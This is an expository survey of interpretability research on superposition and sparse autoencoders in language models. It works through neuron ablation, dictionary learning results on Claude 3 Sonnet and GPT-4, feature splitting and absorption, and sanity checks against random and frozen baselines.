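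Suppose a later layer reads a feature as a weighted sum of several neurons' activations. Setting one neuron to zero removes its term, so if the feature is spread evenly over *r* neurons, the reading loses 1/*r* of its strength. In the network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained to compute in superposition, removing one neuron would therefore weaken the ten to twelve features it contributes to by about a sixth each, and leave the others unchanged.

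Whether removing a neuron changes any answers depends on the margin between the scores. In the invented "social security" example, the phrase scored 6 and the unrelated phrase scored 5. If the experimenter removes one of the two neurons that the unrelated phrase doesn't activate, the scores become 4 and 5, and the network can no longer distinguish the phrases. Removing the third neuron instead makes the scores 4 and 0, a clearer separation than before, because the removal takes away interference as well as signal.

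The theory therefore suggests that removing any one neuron should usually do limited damage, that the damage should fall on unrelated kinds of input, and that the network should do better on some inputs. The class-by-class ablations of 2018 agree with the first and third predictions, although the small gains on some classes may be chance. They fit the second less well, because removing the neuron for beds or the one for waterfalls hurt related classes together, as one would expect if each neuron carried a single feature.

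Capacity theory also predicts that the most important features should get dimensions of their own, so a dedicated neuron should be more important than a shared one. In the worked example with four features, suppose one neuron carries the first feature and the other carries the middle two. Holding the first neuron's output at its mean adds 9 to the loss, and doing the same to the shared neuron adds 3. If selective neurons were dedicated ones, removing them should have done the most damage. Morcos and colleagues found that it tended to do less damage in the CIFAR-10 network, and that selectivity made no difference to the damage within the later layers of the convolutional networks.

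The 2018 experiments do not refute the theory of superposition, because class selectivity is a poor guide to how many features a neuron carries, as edge detectors and the neuron for cats and trucks show. The experiments ranked neurons by their responses to classes, but superposition is about features, which nobody had identified in those networks. The lack of correlation between class selectivity and the damage from removing a neuron is therefore compatible with heavy superposition or with none.

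Redundancy is the other obstacle. Removing a neuron that has a copy elsewhere in the layer does no damage, but this has nothing to do with superposition. Copies are closer to its opposite, since a layer that is short of dimensions is unlikely to use two for the same feature. Some networks of this period show signs of redundancy, such as the CIFAR-10 network of Amjad and colleagues. Removing one neuron at a time can't distinguish a feature with a copy from a feature spread thinly over many neurons.

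Language models show the same ambiguity, even when researchers choose a neuron for the feature it responds to. Gurnee and colleagues set one French neuron to zero in each of two models and measured the loss on French text. It rose by 8% in the model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in the model with 6.9 billion, and the loss on other text barely changed in either. The larger model may have more neurons for French, may have split the feature into finer ones, or may need the feature less because it has better information about each word, and none of these explanations requires superposition.

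A more direct test would remove neurons in groups and record the damage to each feature separately. If a feature is spread evenly over six neurons, each removal should weaken its reading by a sixth. If two neurons are copies and the later layer needs only one, the feature should be undamaged until both are removed. The extra damage that Meyes and colleagues saw when they removed two neurons together fits copies, but a spread-out feature whose reading drops below a threshold can produce it too. Separating the two cases would require measuring the reading itself, which means knowing which direction carries the feature.

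## 2023–2024: Dictionary learning finds readable features

Elhage and colleagues had suggested training networks without superposition, searching a trained network for its feature directions, or combining the two. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), also at Anthropic, describe trying the first approach by training models to activate very few neurons at a time, in some cases only one. This removed the superposition, but neurons could still respond to unrelated things.

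They explain this with a model that has a single on-off neuron. Each input contains one of four equally common features, and the feature determines which word comes next. If the neuron turns on only for the first feature, the model predicts the right word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three words. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for the first two features, the model always splits its probability evenly between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training a model to predict words therefore favours a neuron with two meanings, even without superposition.

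Bricken and colleagues left the trained network unchanged and used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for directions in its activations. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had already tried one on a small transformer. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues built on that attempt in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), published a few weeks before Bricken and colleagues' results.

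### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. Here the input is *x*, the activations that one layer of a language model produces for one token. The language model doesn't change while the sparse autoencoder (SAE) trains. The SAE has one hidden layer, usually much wider than *x*. The studies call the units in this layer features, but "latent" is a safer name because it leaves open whether a unit matches anything the language model represents.

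Bricken and colleagues used this version:

*f* = ReLU(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

The SAE first subtracts a fixed vector *b*, which acts as a baseline for the layer. The encoder then computes a weighted sum for each latent, adds a constant from the list *c*, and applies ReLU, so every latent is either zero or positive. The decoder has a direction *d*ᵢ in activation space for each latent. It multiplies each direction by the latent's activation *f*ᵢ, sums the results, and adds *b* back to get the reconstruction *x̂*.

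Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over many tokens:

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the sum of the latents' activations. The researchers choose λ, and a larger value leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. The directions need a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE could halve every activation and double every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

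Each latent has encoder weights that detect it and a decoder direction that it adds. These can differ, as they did for the dog in the first invented layer, with neurons A and B. Cunningham and colleagues used the same numbers for both. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues and published a comment with it, kept them separate and found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between them. He argues that they serve different purposes, because the encoder has to avoid interference from similar features while the decoder only has to represent its own feature.

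### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. Neuron activations are measured as changes from the resting level, so they can be negative.

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 |
| boat | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| clock | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three. If it is 0.5 below its resting level, the picture might show a boat or a clock.

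A picture with a dog at strength 2 and nothing else gives *x* = (2, 0). An SAE that has learned the three directions can rebuild this vector in many ways. The directions add up to zero, so raising all three latents by the same amount *t* doesn't change the reconstruction.

| *t* | Latents (dog, boat, clock) | Reconstruction | Sum of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| 0.5 | (2.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (2, 0) | 3.5 |
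| 1 | (3, 1, 1) | (2, 0) | 5 |

The reconstruction error is zero in every row, so only the penalty separates them. The sum is 2 + 3*t*, and *t* can't be negative because no latent can be. The sum is therefore smallest at *t* = 0, where only the latent for dogs is active.

The penalty gives the right answer here because the picture shows only a dog. A picture with a dog at strength 3 and a faint boat and clock at strength 1 would produce the same activations, and the SAE would activate only its dog feature. The SAE relies on the assumption that few features are active at once, which the activations can't confirm for a single input.

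The encoder also has to compute the feature strengths in one step. Suppose its weights are the three directions and *c* is zero. For the dog it computes 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU turns these into (2, 0, 0), which is correct. For a dog and a boat, both at strength 2, it computes 1, 1 and −2, which ReLU turns into (1, 1, 0), so both objects appear at half their strength. A slower search over combinations would have found (2, 2, 0). Bricken and colleagues preferred the weaker method partly because the exact search is too hard for a neural network to carry out in general, so a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model itself can't access.

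The penalty also distorts the activations it selects. If only the dog latent is active, at some value *a*, the loss is (2 − *a*)² + λ*a*, which is smallest at *a* = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE would therefore report 1.9 instead of 2. To avoid this shrinkage, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the ReLU with a function called TopK, which keeps the *k* largest latents and sets the rest to zero:

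*f* = TopK(*W*(*x* − *b*))

The loss is then the reconstruction error alone, because *k* already fixes how many latents are active. With *k* = 1, the picture of the dog gives exactly (2, 0, 0), but the code for the picture of a dog and a boat leaves out one of the two objects. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that using the same number of latents for every token is probably not ideal. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) still describes SAEs using the same general scheme of an encoder, a decoder and a sparsity constraint.

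An SAE can have a low loss without learning meaningful latents. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could give every possible activation vector its own latent. It would reconstruct activations perfectly with one active latent per token, but the latents would explain nothing. Researchers therefore have to examine the latents themselves.

### Scoring latents automatically

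Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly with the residual streams of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. They scored thousands of latents with a method that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons. GPT-4 reads a few text fragments that strongly activate a latent and describes what they have in common. GPT-3.5 then uses only this description to predict the latent's activation on other fragments, some with high activations and some picked at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

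The scores were far from perfect. Among the first five latents of one layer, one for the letter "W" and words beginning with it scored 0.55, one for legal terms 0.19, and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" −0.11.

In the early layers, the latents still scored much higher than the alternatives, which were the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The comparison used 150 directions from each. The advantage shrank with depth. In layer 4, the latents did about as well as independent component analysis, and in the final layer they were barely ahead. The SAEs may have worked less well there, or the scoring may have failed to capture what late latents do, since people can often explain these latents best by their effect on the output.

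The residual stream has no neurons in the strict sense, so this result is not a comparison with neurons. The stream's coordinates scored no better than random directions. In an appendix, the researchers turned to MLP neurons and reported "mixed success". Many latents were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others never activated. In the middle and later layers, a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons could have fewer active latents than neurons.

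SAEs with fewer latents than the residual stream has dimensions produced latents that scored just as well for readability, although these SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately. Readable latents alone are therefore not evidence of superposition.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the directions. In one of their sentences, Alice and Bob go to the store, Alice gives a snack to someone, and the model has to predict the name "Bob". They ran the model on a second version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", and copied latents from that run into the first, one after another. This moved the model's predictions towards those for the second sentence, with fewer and smaller edits than were needed with principal components. At least on this task, the latents isolated what the model relied on better than principal components did.

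### A layer of 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues made the most direct comparison with neurons. They trained a one-block transformer with 512 ReLU neurons in its MLP, collected 8 billion activation vectors from the MLP, and used them to train SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. They mostly analyzed an SAE with 4,096 latents, or eight per neuron. One of the transformer's neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

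Their clearest latent responds to Arabic script, which a computer can easily identify because the characters have their own codes. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated this latent. That share was 98% when the latent was strongly active and 25% when it was barely active. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Holding latents at high values made the model write text that matched the latents' descriptions.

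No single neuron responds to Arabic script as the latent does. The researchers looked at the 20 inputs that most activated each of the 512 neurons and found only one input that contained Arabic script. The neuron whose activity most resembled the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The latent's direction has weights with a magnitude of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. Someone who studied this layer neuron by neuron would almost certainly have missed that it distinguishes Arabic from other scripts.

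The researchers had picked this latent, along with others for DNA sequences and Hebrew, because they were easy to check. To assess typical latents, they asked a team member, Adam Jermyn, to rate latents and neurons in random order without knowing which were which. He rated 412 activation ranges across 162 latents and neurons. The examples covered all activation strengths, not only the highest, which guards against the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. His rubric covered how confident he was in a description, how well the examples and the unit's effects on the output matched it, and how specific it was.

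| Measure | Latents | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| median human rating (above 8 is "quite interpretable") | 12 | 0 |
| how often a language model could tell, from a description, which tokens the unit makes more likely (chance is 50%) | 74% | 58% |
| median correlation with the closest match in a second model | 0.72 | 0.46 |

A score of 0 means that Jermyn couldn't even form a hypothesis about the neuron. He was the only rater, was also an author, and judged a small sample, but the gap is too large for the sample size to explain. The automated scores in the second row show a smaller gap in the same direction.

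The third row comes from a second transformer, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Latents recurred across the two models more reliably than neurons did. However, the SAEs might have found the same latents because the text was the same, not because the two networks compute the same things. To test this, the researchers shuffled the entries within each of the transformer's weight matrices and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of its latents responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. The text alone therefore can't account for latents such as the one for Arabic script.

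Nanda's replication, on a different one-layer model, found that a significant fraction of the latents were interpretable. A single neuron accounted well for the direction of about 4% of them, and another 4% needed between two and ten neurons. The directions of the remaining 92% were spread over many neurons. More than half of his latents belonged to a group that was almost never active, and nearly all of these had the same encoder weights. He could not work out what they represented.

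The number of latents also affects what each one represents. With 512 latents, the SAE had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 it had three, an effect Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. A larger SAE had more than a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts. These distinctions match differences in what the model predicts next, but the splitting leaves it unclear whether a layer has a definite number of features. The researchers took no position on whether the network is really built from such features or whether they are a convenient description.

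### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

A one-layer transformer can do very little, so the result might not have carried over to models that people use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues studied Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that March. They trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model.

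Some of the latents were far more abstract than any in the small model. One responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. Another responds to errors in code in several programming languages, including misspelled variables and division by zero, but not to a misspelled word in an English sentence.

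To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers held latents at artificial values. With the bridge latent at ten times its highest observed value, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. With the error latent at three times its highest value, it reported an error in correct code. With the same latent at a strongly negative value, it ignored a real error and gave the output that the corrected code would have produced. These effects fit the labels, which the researchers had chosen only by looking at what activates each latent. The experiments show that the directions can affect the model's output, but because the values were far outside the normal range, they are weaker evidence of what the directions do when the model runs undisturbed.

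Removing latents comes closer to that. When asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the model correctly preferred Sacramento to Albany. The five latents whose removal weakened this preference most were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the question was about his team's biggest rival, the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect. The researchers call this example somewhat cherry-picked, and found that the same procedure often turned up latents with a less obvious connection to the answer.

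Their comparison with neurons had to be indirect, since the residual stream has none. The MLPs in earlier layers write to it, though, so a latent might just copy one of their neurons. For 82% of the latents in a random sample, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3. The researchers then inspected 50 random latents and 50 random neurons by hand, and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, also wrote descriptions for 100 of each and predicted activations from them. On average, its predictions were significantly more accurate for the latents. The latents also scored higher on a scale from 0 to 3 for how closely the activating text matches the description.

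Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on the residual stream of GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the model. Earlier large SAEs had wasted much of their capacity on dead latents, which never activate. About 65% of the latents in Anthropic's largest SAE were dead. Changes to the training procedure lowered the share to 7% in OpenAI's largest SAE.

They measured the quality of latents in several ways, using the residual stream's coordinates for comparison. For each of 61 yes-or-no properties of text, such as whether it is positive, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer, and latents did substantially better than coordinates. In GPT-2 small, they also estimated that removing one latent changes the scores of 10% to 14% of possible next tokens, compared with about 60% for one coordinate.

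Of the four studies, only the one-layer experiment and the appendix on Pythia compare latents with neurons from the same layer. The others show that latents are easier to interpret than neurons elsewhere in the model, or than coordinates that nobody expected to be interpretable. All four compare individual latents with individual neurons rather than comparing circuits, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers reported circuits of neurons that were as sparse as circuits of latents. Two of the models studied, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, are now several generations old.

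### The parts that stay unreadable

The Arabic-script latent refutes the claim that a layer's activations have no readable parts under any description. People can say what the latent responds to, check this over millions of tokens, and predict what happens when they remove it. The same experiment strengthens the claim that neurons are opaque, since the 512 neurons in the same layer had a median rating of zero. Neither result is much evidence about whether a person can follow the computation. The latents in the Kobe Bryant example come from a single layer and show which intermediate facts matter, but not how the model gets from one to the next.

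These studies leave open the weaker claim that important parts of the activations have no readable description. All four teams reported that their SAEs left something out. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with their SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 25 to 40. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% could be missing.

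Some of the reported scores can make reconstructions look better than they are. Bricken and colleagues report that their SAE with 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the MLP's contribution to predicting text, where 0% means doing no better than setting the whole layer to zero. One with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. By a similar measure, the GPT-4 autoencoder scored 98.2%. But setting the residual stream to zero ruins a language model, so even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. For example, if the normal loss were 2.0 and zeroing the stream raised it to 12.0, a reconstruction with a loss of 2.18 would recover 98.2% of the difference. Yet an increase of 0.18 can separate a good model from a much weaker one. Gao and colleagues therefore also asked how much training a model would need to reach the same loss. With their reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as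 a model trained with 10% of the computation used to train GPT-4.

Adding latents reduces the error but may not eliminate it. Gao and colleagues fit the trend much better when they assumed that some error remains however many latents they add. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise that no list of directions can capture. Bricken and colleagues similarly suspect that some features may need several dimensions, in which case an SAE would keep splitting them into more latents.

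SAEs also miss many rare concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet can name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. They estimate that an SAE would need on the order of a billion living latents to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. A missing latent doesn't always mean that the information is missing, since latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But a list of latents would still give an incomplete account of what the model knows about London.

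The labels given to latents can be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that responds to the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covered every use of "stop" would still get a high automatic score, because the scoring does little to penalise false alarms. Gao and colleagues also judged that a large fraction of the latents' activations, especially in GPT-4, were not yet specific enough to count as monosemantic.

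In a language model, unlike in the toy models of 2022, nobody knows the correct list of features. Templeton and colleagues write that the loss is only a proxy for interpretability, and that they can't say how to balance accuracy against sparsity or how to recognise the right balance. Cunningham and colleagues had reasoned that if a layer had a single correct set of features, the reconstruction might get abruptly worse once the penalty forced the SAE to use too few. Instead, they found a smooth trade-off, which they took as some evidence against a single correct set. Later researchers have tested SAEs against known answers and simpler methods, with mixed results. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) is a critical survey of the method.

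## 2024–2026: Are the learned features the network's own?

The four studies of 2023 and 2024 mainly showed that people can interpret SAE latents. But an SAE is a separate network from the language model, so a good description of a latent does not establish that the language model has a matching feature or uses it.

The answers can differ, as the invented layer that carries brightness and dogs shows. Suppose an SAE on that layer has a latent that is active only for bright photographs with a dog. The latent is readable because a person can easily describe it. The information is also present in the layer, because a bright photograph with a dog has its own point, (4, 5). But the layer reaches that point by adding the arrow for dogs to the arrow for brightness, so it has no separate feature for bright dogs. The next layer, which classifies photographs as "day" or "night" from 2A − B, doesn't use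 the information about dogs.

In their survey, Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels.

| Level | What a test has to show | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| representation | some decoder predicts the feature better than a guess made without the activations | present |
| accessibility | a decoder of a stated type reads the feature to a stated accuracy | present |
| identification | the method recovers the feature's own direction | present as a unit |
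| functional substitution | the model behaves the same when the reconstruction replaces the activations | used, as a whole |
| causal deployment | changing the feature changes the behaviour along the claimed path | used |
| mechanistic faithfulness | the account predicts the results of new interventions | used, and in the way claimed |

The scale leaves out readability because a person may be able to describe a latent even if nothing in the network matches it. Many latents meet the standard for representation, and changing some of them changes the output. The evidence on identification is much worse.

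### Splitting and absorption

When Bricken and colleagues enlarged their SAE, one latent for base64 split into three. The network may make these finer distinctions, or the training objective may favour more latents whatever the network does. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on 100-dimensional data with exactly two features, where every point lay near one of two centres. For almost any reasonable sparsity penalty, 1,000 latents built at random had a lower loss than the best possible two. Splitting alone is therefore not evidence that a network has many fine features. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found a simple two-valued property of word position spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with nothing obvious in common.

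Absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied features that form a hierarchy, such as "begins with S" and the word "short". Whenever the second is present, so is the first. Suppose the two features have perpendicular arrows of length 1, and the SAE has one latent for each.

| Word | S latent | "short" latent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sun", without absorption | 1 | 0 | 1 |
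| "short", without absorption | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "sun", with absorption | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "short", with absorption | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With absorption, the direction of the "short" latent is the sum of both arrows, so it reconstructs the activations for "short" by itself. The reconstruction is perfect with or without absorption, but the penalty is lower with it. If the SAE has to keep its directions at length 1, the absorbing latent needs an activation of 1.41, which is still less than the total of 2 without absorption. The example has two features in two dimensions, so it involves no superposition. The sparsity penalty alone favors an S latent that is inactive on some words beginning with S.

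Chanin and colleagues found a case of this in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. One latent looked like a good detector of words that begin with S, but it did not activate on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. Setting the "short" latent to zero lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the average wrong letter, by more than 6. Zeroing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Someone who read only the S latent's top examples would see only words beginning with S and have no reason to suspect an exception.

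Shi and colleagues report that the average absorption rate in these experiments reached about 35% and rose as SAEs became wider and sparser. The rate depends on three hand-set thresholds, and the tests on trained models cover only first-letter spelling. So absorption does happen, but nobody knows how common it is for other concepts.

SAEs with too few latents do the opposite and merge features that tend to occur together, an error that Chanin and colleagues call hedging. But in the toy models of 2022, the network itself merged features that always occurred together when it had too few dimensions to represent them separately, so an SAE that merges them may be describing the network correctly.

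### Other widths and other random seeds

If an SAE finds the network's own units, its latents should not depend much on how many the researcher chooses. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete, and made up of units that don't break down into smaller ones.

To test completeness, they moved latents from a large SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activations. Adding the latents that resembled nothing in the smaller SAE cut its squared error by about 10%, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. To test whether latents can be split into simpler parts, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 SAE. With only 2,304 latents, about four of them active for each direction, it explained 55% of the directions' variance. They concluded that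 many latents are combinations of simpler concepts.

The invented layer shows why training would produce such combinations. If the SAE has separate latents for dogs and brightness, with directions of length 1, their activations for a bright photograph with a dog are 2.24 and 4.24, a total of 6.48. A single latent for bright dogs has an activation of only 6.40. The reduction is small here, but a TopK SAE that allows one active latent can reconstruct the layer's activations for the photograph only with the combined latent.

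Shi and colleagues raise two objections. The cut-off for "resembled nothing" is an arbitrary point on a continuous range of similarities. The second SAE only rebuilds directions, and nobody checked whether its parts correspond to anything in the model's activations or affect the model's behaviour. The study is good evidence that latents are not the smallest units an SAE could find, but weaker evidence about what the network's units are.

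Decomposing a network's weights instead of its activations may avoid the dependence on width. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Bushnaq and colleagues (2026), who did this for a language model with about 67 million parameters. Training kept about 6,500 to 7,000 parts in use, whether they allowed half or four times their usual number. In the sparse dictionaries they trained for comparison, the number of features in use grew with the number allowed. However, one can still find supposedly unimportant parts of the weight decomposition whose removal changes the output drastically.

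The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Leask and colleagues had found a more encouraging result. When they trained two SAEs of 3,072 latents from different starting weights, 94% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. But a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. If one SAE learned two directions at right angles and the other learned the same pair turned by 45 degrees within their plane, every latent would pass this test, although the two sets might need quite different descriptions.

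Something like this may happen in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Shi and colleagues, estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in a new training run. The stable latents carried most of what mattered for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text and had little effect individually. As a group, they occupied much the same subspace in each run, but along different axes. This is a much milder failure than finding something unrelated each time, but a label for an unstable latent still describes only one training run.

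### Tests with known answers

All these tests compare one SAE with another, because nobody has the correct list of features for a language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data with a known list. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features, and built each data point by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. In one version of the data, all features were equally common. In the other, which is closer to real text, the most common feature occurred in about one data point in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000.

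They made the task easier by giving each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The four designs differ in how they enforce sparsity. BatchTopK loosens TopK's limit by fixing only the average number of active latents over a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka SAEs require the first latents in the list to reconstruct the input on their own.

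| Design | Recovered, equally common features | Recovered, unequally common features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

The three designs that failed on equally common features still explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% but recovered almost only the most common features. Reconstruction quality alone would not have revealed these failures. The bias toward common features is consistent with the findings on Claude 3 Sonnet, where a concept's chance of having its own latent depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text.

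The features in these data may be harder to recover than they seem. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features produce a false signal of about 0.45 in each absent feature. Even with the correct directions, a one-step readout would give about 40 absent features a higher value than a feature that is active at strength 1. Real layers have many more dimensions and might be easier. But TopK recovered nearly every direction when the features were equally common, so the data contained enough information to find them.

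Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit, which leaves training less room to find another solution. They also tested the four designs on a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) in which features are correlated, as real ones probably are. TopK again did best, with an average cosine of 0.64 to 0.83 between true features and their nearest latents, against 0.31 to 0.50 for the others. They don't recommend TopK on this basis, because its advantage disappeared in their tests on language models.

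In 2024 Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers that had learned to predict moves from transcripts of chess and Othello games. The position of every piece is known at each move, so they could check which board properties the latents captured. According to Shi and colleagues, the best chess SAEs scored 0.48 for coverage of these properties and 0.85 for reconstructing the board, while linear probes scored 0.98 on both. The network clearly contained the information, and the SAEs recovered a good part of it, but less than the probes, which were trained to find specific board properties.

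### Random networks and frozen latents

Another kind of test removes something that should matter and checks whether the score falls. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) removed the language model's training and found that SAEs could still produce interpretable latents, as reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words it receives, so an SAE can find latents that respond to particular words. Bricken and colleagues had already found many latents for single tokens after shuffling a model's weights. Readable latents can therefore reflect the text rather than anything the network has learned.

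SAEs do better on the same control in chess, where the right answers are known. When a chess transformer had random weights instead of trained ones, coverage fell from 0.48 to 0.11 and board reconstruction from 0.85 to 0.01. The weaker results on language models therefore seem to come partly from the measures that researchers use for language.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and crippled the SAE instead. They worked mainly with the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs of 73,728 latents, and compared normal SAEs with three others:

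- a frozen decoder, in which the latents' directions stay at their random starting values
- a frozen encoder, in which the weights that detect each latent stay random
- a soft-frozen decoder, in which each direction may move, but only while its cosine with the starting direction stays at or above 0.8

The idea for the soft-frozen version came from observing that, 5% of the way through training, explained variance had reached 0.80 (its final value was 0.86), while most directions were still close to where they had started.

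The table gives the scores for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents. The probing score measures how well the single best latent predicts a property of a text, such as its language or sentiment; guessing scores 0.5. In the editing test, the researchers transfer some latents' values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The score is high if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

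| Score | Normal | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| probing, best latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| probing, best five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Automated descriptions predicted the activity of the soft-frozen latents with an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for normal latents. Many of the soft-frozen latents seemed to stand for abstract things, such as words expressing kindness.

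The baselines "match" normally trained SAEs, as the paper's summary puts it, only if one picks the best baseline for each score, because no single frozen SAE matches the normal one throughout. Each setting had three runs. Across the layers and models tested, the normal SAEs were significantly better at explaining variance in all 30 comparisons, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

The soft-frozen decoder, the variant closest to a normal SAE, is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any feature at right angles to that point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions overlap by only about 0.02, so the SAE can learn a great deal within the limit. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that a random direction has almost no chance of starting with a cosine of at least 0.8 to a given feature,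 but a latent can be useful without being that close.

Their best reply is an experiment in which they tightened the limit to 0.95, which lowers the possible overlap with such a feature to about 0.3. The explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The probing and editing scores therefore depend very little on whether the directions are right. For probing, the researchers point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

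Other tests do distinguish trained SAEs from random ones. Makelov and colleagues tested whether changing a few latents could make GPT-2 small complete a sentence as if it had read a different one, and an SAE with a frozen random decoder did markedly worse than trained ones. Chanin (2026) audited standard scores and found one unreliable. Shi and colleagues report that a set of latents with exactly correct directions and activations ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on that score. The null tests therefore remove much of the support that high benchmark scores seemed to give SAEs, but they don't show that SAEs learn nothing. Korznikov and colleagues likewise call their findings a critique of evaluation, not a verdict on SAEs.

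### Latents that still mix

Even the claim that latents are readable needs some qualification. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, point out that automated scoring has no outside reference, because language models both write and judge the descriptions. A low score may also mean either that the latent responds to a jumble of inputs or that the description missed a suffix or topic the inputs share. Their tool compares several independent descriptions of each latent so that a person can decide whether the latent or the description is at fault.

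Ait Hou and Hwa checked whether SAEs remove the effect of word form that they had found in neurons. In GPT-2, 18% to 32% of the active latents in a layer barely distinguished two senses of the same word, compared with 19% to 36% in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. The share was nearly the same in an SAE with four times as many latents. One GPT-2 latent was automatically labeled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". It responded about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and was active on 47.5% of inputs.

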